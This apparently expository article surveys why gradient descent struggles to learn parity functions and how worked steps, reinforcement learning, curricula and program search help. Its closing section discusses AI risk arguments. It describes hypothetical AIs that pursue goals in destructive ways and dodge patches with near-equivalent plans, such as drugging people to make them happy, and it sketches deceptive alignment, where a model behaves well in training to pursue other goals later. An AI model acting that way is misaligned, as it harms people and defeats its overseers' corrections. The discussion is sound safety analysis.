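The difficulty comes from learning both at once. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.1 with the correct value of its image at the start of training. The product of three scores then has a correlation of only 0.1³ = 0.001 with the final label. With intermediate labels, training can compare each score directly with its correct value, where the correlation is 0.1.

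For an idealised version with Gaussian inputs, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the gradient's information about the target shrinks exponentially with the number of images. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't show that three images are too many. They got more direct evidence by estimating the ratio of signal to sampling noise at the starting weights. They found that with three or more images, noise and rounding errors could hide the signal completely.

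### Training a transformer on the steps

A language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any parity in a single gradient step if the training data include the correct steps. Wies and colleagues had proved in 2023 that recurrent networks can also learn parities efficiently from such data.

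Kim and Suzuki multiply the hidden bits in pairs. For k = 8, the model writes four products of two bits, then two products of those, and finally the answer. To compute a new value, the transformer takes a weighted average of the earlier values and applies a fixed function φ, with φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1 and φ(0) = −1. If the average covers just two values, φ turns it into their product. Two equal values average to +1 or −1, which φ maps to +1, while two different values average to 0, which φ maps to −1. Since φ handles the multiplication, the network only has to learn which two values to use.

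At the start, the weights are spread evenly over all earlier values. The gradient for each weight depends on how well products of two earlier values agree with the value to be predicted. The product of the right pair agrees in every example, while other products agree only by chance, so their effect averages out. With somewhat more than n² examples, the right pair differs enough from the others that one large step shifts nearly all the weight onto it.

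The proof relies on teacher forcing, in which the model computes each value during training from the correct earlier values, not its own predictions. Without it, early mistakes spoil all the later steps. Kim and Suzuki solve this by having the model check its outputs on extra unlabelled inputs. While the outputs at one level of the tree are nearly all −1, and therefore useless, the model sets the later levels to zero. The model then learns one level per gradient step, so k = 32 takes five steps. The loss still compares every value with the correct one, so this method needs the same intermediate labels.

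Their experiments used 100,000 examples with n = 64. For k = 32, they compared four ways of training:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | No better than always answering 0 |
| Correct steps as targets | Some steps improved, but the final answer did not |
| Correct steps with teacher forcing | Learned the parity |
| Correct steps with self-checking | Learned the parity, one level at a time |

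Replacing the repeated single layer with several layers did not help when the final answer was the only target.

Kim and Suzuki also proved a lower bound on the number of gradient steps needed to train on final answers when k is proportional to n and an adversary may choose small errors in the gradient. With exponentially many examples, a polynomial number of steps is not enough. The bound is far weaker for smaller datasets. At n = 100, even with 10²⁴ examples, it requires only about three steps, ignoring constants. The experiments therefore show a much larger gap than the proof guarantees for a dataset of ordinary size.

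A transformer may not need to train on parity if it has learned a suitable single step. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) considers a one-layer transformer trained to recognise "even pairs", which amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string are equal, a parity of two bits. Applying the trained transformer repeatedly and feeding its answers back in gives the parity of the whole string. The researchers designed this procedure, so the transformer did not have to learn how to break the problem down.

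### From parity to any efficient computation

The same approach works beyond parity. Malach proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) that, with suitable training data, even a linear model that predicts one token at a time can learn any function that a computer can compute efficiently. Any such computation can run on a circuit of threshold gates, each of which checks whether a weighted sum of earlier values exceeds a limit. If the training text lists the output of every gate in order, each prediction only requires learning one gate, and efficient methods for that have existed for decades.

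For a parity, this takes surprisingly few steps. One method is to write the number of ones among the hidden bits in binary, starting with the highest digit. If there are ten hidden bits and six of them are ones, the model proceeds as follows:

| Question | Digit |
|---|---|
| Is 6 at least 8? | 0 |
| Is 6 at least 4? | 1 |
| Is 6 − 4 = 2 at least 2? | 1 |
| Is 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 at least 1? | 0 |

The last digit is 0 because six is even. Each digit comes from thresholding a weighted sum of the input bits and the digits already written. Seven digits are enough for any parity on 100 bits.

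Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens the length complexity of a task, and shows that it trades off against the difficulty of each step. Suppose a learner has to find a parity of 64 bits from a tree of smaller parities:

| Bits combined per step | Steps | Candidates for the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 2,016 |
| 4 | 21 | 635,376 |
| 8 | 9 | 4.4 billion |

Using fewer intermediate steps reduces the text to supply but makes the search at each step much harder. Malach points out that intermediate steps don't remove the difficulty of learning, because someone must provide a record of the computation, which can be laborious or impossible.

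Malach's model uses separate weights for every position in the text, so the number of examples it needs grows with the number of steps, T. A language model applies the same weights at every step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) showed that reusing the weights reduces the number of examples to about log T times what a single step requires. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles that number. If the examples contain only the final answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to T, so the same increase in steps can require a thousand times as many.

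The difference in computing time is even greater. If the steps are visible, every token becomes a training example with the text before it as the input, so an efficient method for learning one step can learn the whole computation. But Joshi and colleagues proved that learning from final answers alone can be intractable, even when each step is a linear threshold on the last d tokens. About d² examples contain enough information to learn the function, but no polynomial-time method can learn it from them if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They also constructed a class of next-token predictors that can run any program. With the steps visible, the number of examples needed to learn a program in this class depends mainly on the program's length and hardly on its running time.

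These theorems assume that all the steps come from one consistent procedure. In practice, training data come from many sources, and two people may multiply the same bits in different orders and both be right. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* studies learning from correct solutions whose steps differ, though for linear thresholds instead of parities. It proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that two sources can be enough to make learning intractable, even if every solution is labeled with its source.

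The problem arises when the two sources cover different inputs and no efficient method can predict which source covers a new input. The learner can imitate each source on the inputs that source covers, but it can't tell which to imitate on a new input. It could still give two answers, one of which would usually be right. Learning from an unsorted mixture of solutions can also be intractable, even if a small sample from a single source would be enough. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for a learner that can choose which solutions to collect during training. The number of solutions it needs from each source does not depend on how accurate the final predictor has to be.

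### Absorbing the written steps

Once a network has learned to use the written steps, further training can remove them, as in the multiplication experiments. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that this works. In the proof, a simplified one-layer transformer first learns a sparse parity from examples that include all the steps. Later examples omit one more step at a time, until the network computes the parity directly.

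Learning the same representation from answers alone is computationally hard. But gradient descent can reach weights that direct training fails to find if it first trains on easier targets that lead to them. The network needs these intermediate steps during training but can then answer without them.

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers to track the state of simple machines, such as a counter that returns to zero after reaching a fixed limit. The networks had four layers and the sequences were 15 to 25 steps long, so the networks could not carry out one written step per layer. With the same number of parameters, wide networks absorbed the steps more reliably than deep ones, which suggests that the networks had found a shorter, parallel way to compute the result. Counters with a prime number of states were the hardest to absorb.

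As training removed more intermediate steps, accuracy tended to fall on test inputs from a different distribution, such as one with unusually large or small sums, probably because the networks had learned shortcuts that work on the training distribution. Removing steps gradually may not always be necessary, because in some experiments a single mixture of short and long solutions was enough.

### Reinforcement learning with a few worked solutions

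Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. A reward function scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This appears to remove the need for worked solutions, since checking an answer is often easier than writing out the steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on the parity of all n input bits, with training data containing a few worked solutions.

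In one experiment with n = 50, a quarter of the training texts showed all the running products and the rest showed only the answer. After a transformer had trained on next-token prediction with about ten million texts, its accuracy was still at chance when it always chose the most likely token. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% within a few updates, and its answers grew from one token to 50.

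The transformer had learned to compute the parity before reinforcement learning began, but it rarely used that ability. Of every 100 training texts, 25 contained the steps and began with the first bit of the input. The other 75 gave only the answer, which the model couldn't predict and which matched the first bit about half the time. So about 62 texts began with the first bit, of which 25 continued and 37 stopped there. A model that always picks the most likely token therefore stops after one token and is right only half the time. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping once more than a third of the texts contain the steps, and the experiments found the same threshold.

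Reinforcement learning raises the share of long answers. If the model samples its answers at random, long answers are almost always correct, while short ones are correct half the time. Out of 100 answers, keeping only the correct ones leaves 25 long and about 37 short, which raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, above the threshold. Each round doubles the ratio of long to short answers, so six rounds would be enough even if only 1% of the texts contained the steps.

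Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simpler, linear model, showing that next-token training followed by reinforcement learning takes polynomial time as long as worked solutions are not exponentially rare. But reinforcement learning can only amplify what the model has already learned. When it started too early in their experiments, the answers became longer without becoming correct. In the hardest multiplication task, with seven-digit numbers and steps in 10% of the texts, the model never learned from the worked solutions during next-token training, and reinforcement learning could not succeed either.

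### Curricula and partial solutions

Reinforcement learning has nothing to amplify if a model almost never produces a correct solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task designed to show this. The input is 16 bits. For each input bit, the model writes a bit of its own choice, followed by the parity of all the input bits and chosen bits so far. A model that guesses gets all 16 parities right once in 65,536 attempts on average.

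In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on 1,024 worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a fully correct sequence and 0.1 for one that only had the right format, and it never rose above 0.1. Their own method gives the model the first part of a worked solution to complete. If the model succeeds often enough on an example, the method reveals less of that solution next time. With this method, the model learned the task in fewer than 700 iterations. An earlier method, which also revealed partial solutions but did not adapt to the model's progress, reached a reward of only 0.8 after 16,000 iterations.

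When the solution is complete except for the last two bits, a guess is right half the time, so the model immediately gets useful feedback. It then learns the step before that, and so on back to the beginning. The model's own attempts also contain information that the fixed examples lack. If two attempts differ only in the last chosen bit, the correct parity differs too, which shows that this bit affects the parity.

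The method requires a complete worked solution for every training example, though the model sees less and less of it. The method also did not help models that had already trained on most of the problem types in the test.

In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse two kinds of curriculum, one that gradually shortens the hints and one that gradually lengthens the problems. In their model of parity, the network can already multiply and has to learn which bit to use next. If it starts by choosing at random, the probability of a correct solution is on the order of n^(−(k+1)), or 10⁻²² for k = 10 hidden bits out of n = 100. A curriculum of lengthening problems first rewards the network for finding one hidden bit, then two, and so on. Because the network has already learned the earlier bits at each stage, its chance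 of finding the next one is about 1 in 100. This reduces the number of attempts needed from exponential to polynomial, but someone has to provide correct answers for the shorter parities.

### Rewards for steps and rewards for answers

Scoring every step makes reinforcement learning similar to supervised training. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a one-layer transformer that multiplies the hidden bits in pairs. With a reward for each step, reinforcement learning learns the whole solution in one update. Supervised training without teacher forcing needs one update for each level of the tree of products, or five for k = 32 hidden bits.

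This happens because the methods treat a step that follows a mistake differently. Suppose the first product should be +1 but the model writes −1, and the next step should multiply this product by a bit whose value is +1. The reward for the second step is based on the −1 the model wrote, so the correct continuation is −1. The supervised target is still +1, the value in the worked solution, so a correct multiplication is penalised, and later steps get useful feedback only after the earlier ones are right. Teacher forcing avoids this problem, and supervised training can then also learn all the steps at once. The timing therefore depends on the feedback for each step, not on whether the method is reinforcement learning.

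A reward for the final answer alone is much less informative. As with guessing subsets, a model that identifies nine of the ten hidden bits gets no more reward than one that identifies none. Lyu and colleagues note that for parity, the gradient of such a reward contains little information about the target.

None of these studies shows a network finding the steps of a large parity without help. Networks can learn parities of a few bits from answers alone, but the computation required grows roughly like nᵏ for a parity of k out of n bits. The methods that avoid this growth depend on correct intermediate values, worked solutions in the training data, or a series of easier problems.

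Language models already trained on a lot of text are harder to assess. Tsilivis and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to Llama models on school mathematics, after training them on a mixture of short answers and worked solutions. Some models kept improving after they matched a model trained only on worked solutions, and their answers no longer resembled those in the mixture. The models were probably drawing on their original training data, which may have contained other worked solutions to similar problems.

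## Would a global search find what gradient descent misses?

A global search for the lowest training loss would not necessarily find a parity, because many other functions also have zero loss on the same examples. Forty examples are enough to rule out nearly every wrong parity when n = 30. But a large network can also represent functions that are not parities, including ones that fit all 40 labels and give arbitrary answers on the other billion inputs.

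Gradient descent often finds a solution that fits the training data but fails on new inputs. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 75 million parameters on a parity of 10 hidden bits out of 100. With 1,000 examples, it fitted every training label but got only 49.9% of new inputs right. With 100,000 examples, it fitted 99.8% of the labels and got 50.7% of new inputs right. The fit was so close in both cases that a better optimiser could hardly have improved it.

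Only the parity minimizes the population loss, but a learner with a fixed set of examples can't compute that loss. A global search therefore needs a second criterion to pick the parity from the functions that fit the examples.

### Choosing the shortest program

Shortest-program search is a global search that tries programs in order of length, shortest first, and returns the first that gives the correct label for every example. It stops any program that exceeds a time limit, since some programs never finish.

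Few examples are enough because there are relatively few short programs. An alphabet of ten symbols allows 10²⁰ programs of 20 symbols. If a program is wrong on at least 10% of inputs, the probability that it fits 500 random examples is at most 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. The probability that any such program fits them all is therefore below 0.2%. In general, the number of examples needed is proportional to the length of the program and to the logarithm of the alphabet size.

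The running time, however, is proportional to the number of programs. Testing 10²⁰ of them at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years, and each additional symbol makes the search ten times as long. Singhal and colleagues report a bound for the 10-bit parity that corresponds to a Python program of about 100 characters. With 100,000 examples, the bound guarantees 99.5% accuracy for the shortest program that fits them, but there are about 10²¹¹ possible 100-character strings. A search restricted to parities of 10 bits would have only 17 trillion candidates, so the running time depends heavily on how well the programming language suits the target.

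The statistical-query bounds also apply to exhaustive search, because it tests each candidate by measuring how often the candidate agrees with the labels, which is an average over the data.

### Choosing a random network that fits

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, analyse a different procedure, which draws all of a network's weights at random and repeats this until the network fits every training label. It is more likely to produce functions that many weight settings compute.

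Functions that a small network can compute have an advantage here. A few units of the large network can copy the small one, and the other units have no effect if their output weights are zero. The input weights of those other units can then take any values. If p is the probability that a random network computes the target exactly, the error is below ε with probability 1 − δ once the number of examples exceeds

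(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

Suppose a fully connected network has to learn the parity of 10 bits out of 100, using 1,000 ReLU units and whole-number weights from −16 to 15. By this formula, 100,000 examples guarantee an error below 7.4% with 99% probability. The network has about 102,000 weights, so it could probably memorise the labels instead of learning the parity. But of the weight settings that fit all the labels, almost certainly fewer than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰ get 40% or more of new inputs wrong.

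So with enough data, nearly all the settings that fit the examples also come close to computing the parity. If the same is true of transformers, then in the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, gradient descent reached an extremely unusual kind of solution. Drawing settings at random is impractical, though, because by the same calculation it could take up to about 10³¹⁷⁹ draws. Buzaglo and colleagues cite small experiments on easier tasks in which random networks that fit the data predicted about as well as networks trained by SGD.

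If some labels are wrong, a perfect fit is no longer the right goal. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) studies the smallest network that fits noisy labels and one drawn at random from all the networks that fit them. Both usually predict better than chance but worse than the true function.

### When the right network is not an optimum

The usual training loss is sometimes lower for a wrong network than for the right one. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) hand-built a small recurrent network that recognises strings of a's followed by equally many b's. It works by counting and was correct on every test string, with up to 1,500 a's. Their best network trained by gradient descent was trained on strings with at most 21 a's and first failed at 73.

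The hand-built network gives the correct probability for every next symbol, yet it is not an optimum of the training loss. In any finite sample, some frequencies differ by chance from the true probabilities, and a network can lower its loss by matching them. Penalizing large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, did not make the correct network an optimum.

Lan and colleagues then penalised the number of bits needed to write down the weights. In their encoding, the weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, while 400/999, almost the same number, takes 41. With this penalty, the hand-built network became an optimum within the region they examined.

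This penalty changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent can't minimize it. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) instead used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies networks and keeps the better ones. According to Lan and colleagues, the search found networks that are correct on strings of any length for this task and several similar ones.

### The worst-case cost of fitting a network

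Finding weights that fit the training examples can be hard even for a tiny network. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete for a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit. A fast method for this problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

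The proof turns a puzzle that is already known to be NP-complete into a set of training examples. The puzzle is to divide a number of people into two groups so that no team ends up entirely in one group. With three people and the teams {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the examples are:

| Stands for | Inputs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 000 | + |
| Each person | 100, 010, 001 | − |
| Each team | 110, 011 | + |

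Each hidden unit corresponds to a plane that separates some inputs from 000. The people on the far side of the first plane form one group, and those beyond the second form the other. Because the effects of the inputs add up, a plane that cut off both 100 and 010 would also cut off 110, and the network would mislabel that team. So suitable weights exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution, here {1, 3} and {2}. Six more examples with three extra inputs prevent the output unit from combining the planes in some other way.

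Abrahamsen's *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* shows that, for networks in general, finding the weights that minimize training error is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That is probably harder than the NP-complete problems.

These results concern the worst case and don't imply that training is hard in practice, as Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) point out in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*. The results also hold the network fixed, and using a different network can remove the difficulty. Blum and Rivest give an example in which the output unit is replaced with one that computes exclusive-or. Training this network is also NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit that receives the inputs and all their pairwise products can fit every set of examples that this network can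 fit, and there is a fast method for finding its weights. So training a small network can be hard in the worst case even though large networks easily reach zero training loss.

*Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?* (2018) describes a global search for weights. An SMT solver finds values that satisfy a list of constraints, or proves that none exist. For a network with one-bit weights, the solver took seven days to fit 100 small images of handwritten digits perfectly. The network then got 15% of new images right, compared with 10% for guessing. In another test on 40 images of cats and aeroplanes, the solver found a network that got 95% right and proved that no network within the chosen size limits could do better. The proof applied only to the training images, and accuracy on new ones was much lower.

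### Guessing the weights of a recurrent network

Random guessing is practical when the network has few weights. In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (1996), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used it to find recurrent networks that compute the parity of sequences of 500 to 600 bits. They drew every weight at random between −100 and 100 until a network classified 100 training sequences correctly. This took an average of 2,906 trials with one hidden unit and 250 with a particular design with ten. The resulting networks also classified all 100 test sequences correctly. Simulated annealing, a more sophisticated random search, had needed about 810,000 trials on sequences of 25 to 50 bits.

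The task was to compute the parity of all the bits. A recurrent network applies the same weights to every bit, so longer sequences don't require more weights, and the network only has to switch between two states whenever it reads a one. If the target were the parity of a hidden subset, the network would also have to encode which positions count, and a random guess would be right about all n positions with probability 1/2ⁿ.

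Schmidhuber and Hochreiter (1996), in *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms*, acknowledge that guessing becomes infeasible when a task needs many weights or very precise ones. They used guessing mainly to show that popular test problems were too easy. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, write that random guessing is not a reasonable learning algorithm.

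### Programs written by a language model

Singhal and colleagues tried to make program search feasible by having a language model suggest the programs. For each task, they gave 100 labelled examples to GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, and asked for a short Python function that reproduces the labels. They did this up to five times, ran the programs on another 100 labelled examples and kept the one with the fewest errors. GPT-5 received no feedback between attempts.

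They compared this method with transformers of one to two billion parameters, trained from scratch on the same examples, and with a genetic algorithm, which evolves logical formulas by mutation and recombination. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new inputs of length 100, where guessing would get 50%. The transformer results are from the best of three models.

| Task | GPT-5's program | Transformer | Genetic algorithm |
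|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 100 | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Parity of the first half | 100 | 50.6 | 52.5 |
| Parity of 3 random bits | 100 | 54.3 | 47.0 |
| Parity of 10 random bits | 100 | 51.3 | 54.0 |
| Contains 00111111 | 100 | 51.5 | 51.1 |
| Contains 10101010 | 100 | 55.1 | 49.7 |
| Palindrome | 100 | 51.6 | 87.1 |
| Correctly nested brackets | 100 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Parity after one step of a cellular automaton | 100 | 50.2 | 48.6 |
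| Prime number | 100 | 58.8 | 51.7 |
| Prime after adding 47 | 80.6 | 56.0 | 53.5 |
| Graph with many separate parts | 96.9 | 54.7 | 49.3 |
| Parity of the SHA-256 hash | 50.1 | 51.0 | 49.0 |

Fine-tuning pretrained models of similar size did not help with the parities. Neither did giving 30-billion-parameter models the examples in a prompt and asking for the label directly. The programs GPT-5 wrote from 10-bit examples for the 3-bit parity and for pattern matching were still perfect on 100 bits, while the accuracy of the trained transformers fell to about 50%.

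The method still needs enough examples to identify the rule. For the 10-bit parity, 10 examples gave chance accuracy and 100 gave a perfect program, consistent with the earlier estimate that about 54 examples identify the subset. The cellular automaton task needed 200 examples.

The comparison is less informative about gradient descent. By the sparse parity results, standard training needs on the order of 10,000 examples for 3 hidden bits out of 100, so its failure with 200 reflects a lack of data. For 10 hidden bits it needs about 10¹⁸, so failure with 100,000 is also expected. Singhal and colleagues also prove a lower bound for training that changes one weight at a time using gradients rounded to b bits. The bound is proportional to the square root of the number of subsets, divided by 2ᵇ. For 8-bit gradients it is only about 16,000 examples, ignoring constants, so it does not explain the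 failure with 100,000.

### What the language model already knew

Five guesses would almost never include the right subset out of 17 trillion, so GPT-5 must have worked out the subset from the examples before writing the program. In a record of its reasoning on the 10-bit parity, it set up and solved linear equations, as in Gaussian elimination. Singhal and colleagues chose the subset at random, so GPT-5 couldn't have remembered the answer, but it could use a method it already knew.

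For prime numbers, it also relied on known mathematics, trying rules based on the digits, then remainders after division, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard fast test for primes. For the parity of all bits, it proposed the correct rule almost immediately.

The genetic algorithm shows how much this knowledge matters. It evolved 300 to 500 formulas over 80 generations. The formulas could include exclusive-or, so they could express a parity compactly, yet the algorithm stayed near chance on all four parities. Even if the target has a short formula, that helps little when the search has no good way to find it.

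The hash task also has a short program, because Python's standard library includes SHA-256. Exhaustive search would eventually find that program, but the examples contain no usable hint that the labels come from a hash, so GPT-5 would have had to guess it.

When the rule was changed to add 47 before testing for primes, the closest the experiment came to an unfamiliar rule, accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 often finds the underlying structure. But in the original prime task, checking only for divisibility by the primes up to 31 would give about 81%, so a score this high doesn't require the full rule. On five ordinary datasets (such as income and medical data) with disguised values, the method was about as accurate as standard methods and ranked first on only one dataset.

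The experiment does not separate the effect of GPT-5's knowledge from the effects of its size and the amount of reasoning it did. Separating them would require testing a comparable model that had never encountered these algorithms, or testing GPT-5 on rules unlike any in its training data. GPT-5 was also trained with gradient-based methods, on text that includes explanations of such algorithms. So although gradient descent fails to learn a large parity from labels alone, it can produce a system that solves parities by a known method.

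### Projections instead of gradients

Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, train networks without a loss function. Every unit outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of its weighted input. Small changes in the weights usually leave such an output unchanged, so ordinary gradients are useless. Their method gives each training example its own copy of the network, including the weights, and looks for values that meet two conditions:

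- **A:** Every unit in every copy computes its output correctly, with a weighted input that is not too close to zero.
- **B:** All copies have the same weights, and connected units agree on the values they pass on.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. Let P_A(z) and P_B(z) be the points closest to the current values z that satisfy A and B. Each step then makes the change

z ← z + β [P_B(2P_A(z) − z) − P_A(z)]

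where β is the step size. When the expression in square brackets is zero, P_A(z) satisfies both conditions and the network fits all the examples. Near a point where the conditions almost agree but can't both hold, the expression is not zero, so z keeps moving and can escape. Simply alternating between the two closest points would get stuck there.

In one experiment, Elser and Lal used random logic circuits with 32 inputs and five layers to label the data. They estimated that about 130 to 180 examples contain enough information to determine such a circuit. With 256 or more examples, their method's accuracy on new inputs rose towards 100% within a million steps. A standard ReLU network trained by gradient descent showed no sign of approaching 100%.

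The method found a nine-gate logic circuit for multiplying two-bit numbers, while an exhaustive search found one with eight gates. On a cellular automaton with 16 cells, gradient descent also succeeded when Elser and Lal added a penalty that favours sparse weights. It learned one step of the automaton perfectly from 96 examples. When it had to predict two steps at once, it had trouble fitting even the training data.

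The method succeeds partly because it is built to favor simple circuits. In the circuit experiments, condition A forces most units to depend on at most three inputs, as the gates that produced the data do. The method is also not guaranteed to find a solution, and Elser and Lal note that one can write NP-complete problems in the same form. It keeps separate values for every example, so the statistical-query bounds do not obviously apply to it, but none of their experiments tested a parity with many hidden bits.

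### Evolution has the same limit

Evolution also improves a solution in small steps, but without computing a gradient. Leslie Valiant proposed a model of it, which Reyzin describes in terms of learning. An organism responds to each condition x with r(x), which is +1 or −1, and the ideal response is h(x). Its performance is the average of r(x)h(x). In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of r, and selection favours those that perform noticeably better than r. If no variant does, selection picks one that performs about as well as r. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class within a polynomial number of generations, using polynomial computation.

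Performance is the correlation between r and h, so a learner that uses correlational queries can simulate the whole process. Vitaly Feldman proved the converse in 2008, showing that for every class such queries can learn efficiently, some evolutionary algorithm evolves it (recounted in *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs*, 2020). Evolution in this model is therefore exactly as powerful as learning from correlational queries, and it can't find a parity of about half the input bits.

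Changing the details of the model makes little difference. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that the equivalence still holds when the ideal function slowly changes. *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (Yu and Zhou, 2009) shows that any class that can evolve to perform slightly better than chance under every distribution of conditions can also evolve to perform almost perfectly. Evolution is quite versatile within these limits. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) constructs a large class of evolutionary algorithms that improve steadily when performance is measured by squared error.

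Evolutionary search can still do well when partial solutions score better than none, as they do for palindromes but not for parities. The genetic algorithm in the experiment by Singhal and colleagues recognised palindromes with 87% accuracy, because a formula that compares only some of the mirrored pairs still detects some of the non-palindromes.

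## What do these limits show about risk arguments that assume a powerful search?

Several well-known arguments about AI risk assume a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal. The conclusion is that the way that scores best on the stated goal will often be one the system's designers never wanted. Yet gradient descent fails to find the best solution to a parity problem, even though the goal is exact and the solution is small. Some critics of the risk arguments similarly reason that if training is a local search, it may be unable to reach a disastrous optimum.

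### Extreme solutions to ordinary goals

In what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, an AI does what someone asked, but in an unforeseen and destructive way that satisfies the request best. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 12* (2014) gives the example of an AI that is told to make people smile and manipulates their facial muscles or brain chemistry instead of making them happy.

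Edge instantiation is a more specific hypothesis about where the best-scoring solution lies. Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation* (2016), argues that for most goals people might try to write down, this solution is at an extreme edge of the space of possibilities. He draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features that the goal leaves out to extreme values. For example, the goal of producing as many smiling faces as possible leaves out their size. The material in one solid face can make eight faces of half the diameter, so the highest count comes from faces the size of molecules.

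In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add four buckets of water and stop. If the score rises with the amount of water, adding 4,000 buckets scores higher than adding four, so the AI floods the building. Capping the score doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, and a simple plan has a 99.9% chance of success. Building extra machines that keep refilling the cauldron might raise that chance to 99.99%, so an agent that maximises its expected score builds them.

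Asking for any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 would still allow the system to flood the building. Yudkowsky points out that a single stage that ranks options can be enough to select that plan. For instance, the part that suggests plans might favour those that take up the least disk space, and an extreme plan might be the first it suggests.

The argument assumes that a highly capable system need not share human goals, and that human values are too complex to write down in full. It also assumes a search that covers a very wide range of options. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner described outcome maximisation as taking a "global perspective" and called it an unnatural way to think about making AI safe. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require the search to find the exact maximum, but the search must be strong enough to reach extreme options that people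 did not consider.

### Why a ban can lead to a similar plan

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital, describes how forbidding each bad plan as it comes up could fail. The AI changes its plan just enough to avoid each new penalty and keeps what made the plan score well. In the article's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. After further penalties, it plans to pay humans to administer the drugs, and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take them voluntarily.

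This requires a domain where a forbidden plan has too many near equivalents for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a programmer can ban the centre square and be certain that no other square serves the same purpose. This also requires that the designers be unable to specify exactly what they want. Chess has too many good moves to list, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches.

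Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, largely agreed in a discussion below the article. But he took the problem as a reason not to build systems that maximise an explicit goal with patches added to it, and he expected reasonable developers to explore other designs. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was about whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expected that they would, including the agents Christiano preferred, which are meant to act in ways a human overseer would approve of.

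### The objection from local search

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to reward in the behaviour the system tried, rather than comparing all possible behaviours and installing the best one. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, published on the website TurnTrout, is based on this point.

Theorems guarantee that certain reinforcement learning algorithms find the best policy. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of the value of every situation and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. In value iteration, the drug's high value would spread back through the table until the agent set off to get it. But the guarantees require conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action, which would quickly destroy an agent in the real world. Training can't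 reinforce taking the drug if the agent never tries it.

An agent that explores at random may never find a large reward. Suppose it earns 100 points for making 30 left-or-right turns correctly but nothing for getting only 29 right. As with a parity, a nearly correct solution earns no more than a wrong one. If the agent turns at random, it succeeds about once in a billion attempts, so the reward adds an average of about a ten-millionth of a point per attempt. In a million attempts, there is a 99.9% chance that the agent never earns it.

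Turner concluded that agents trained in this way generally will not come to value reward above everything else, and advised researchers to stop looking for goals that are safe to maximise. Turner credits Quintin Pope with helping to develop the idea. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope also denies that realistic machine-learning systems simply maximise their reward function.

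A related argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The model needs at least a long-term goal and an understanding that it is being trained. Neither trait helps with deception without the other, so the gradient should not increase either when both are absent. In the simplest version, the gain from deception is a·b, where a and b measure the strength of the two traits. The slope with respect to each trait equals the strength of the other, so both slopes are zero when a and b are zero.

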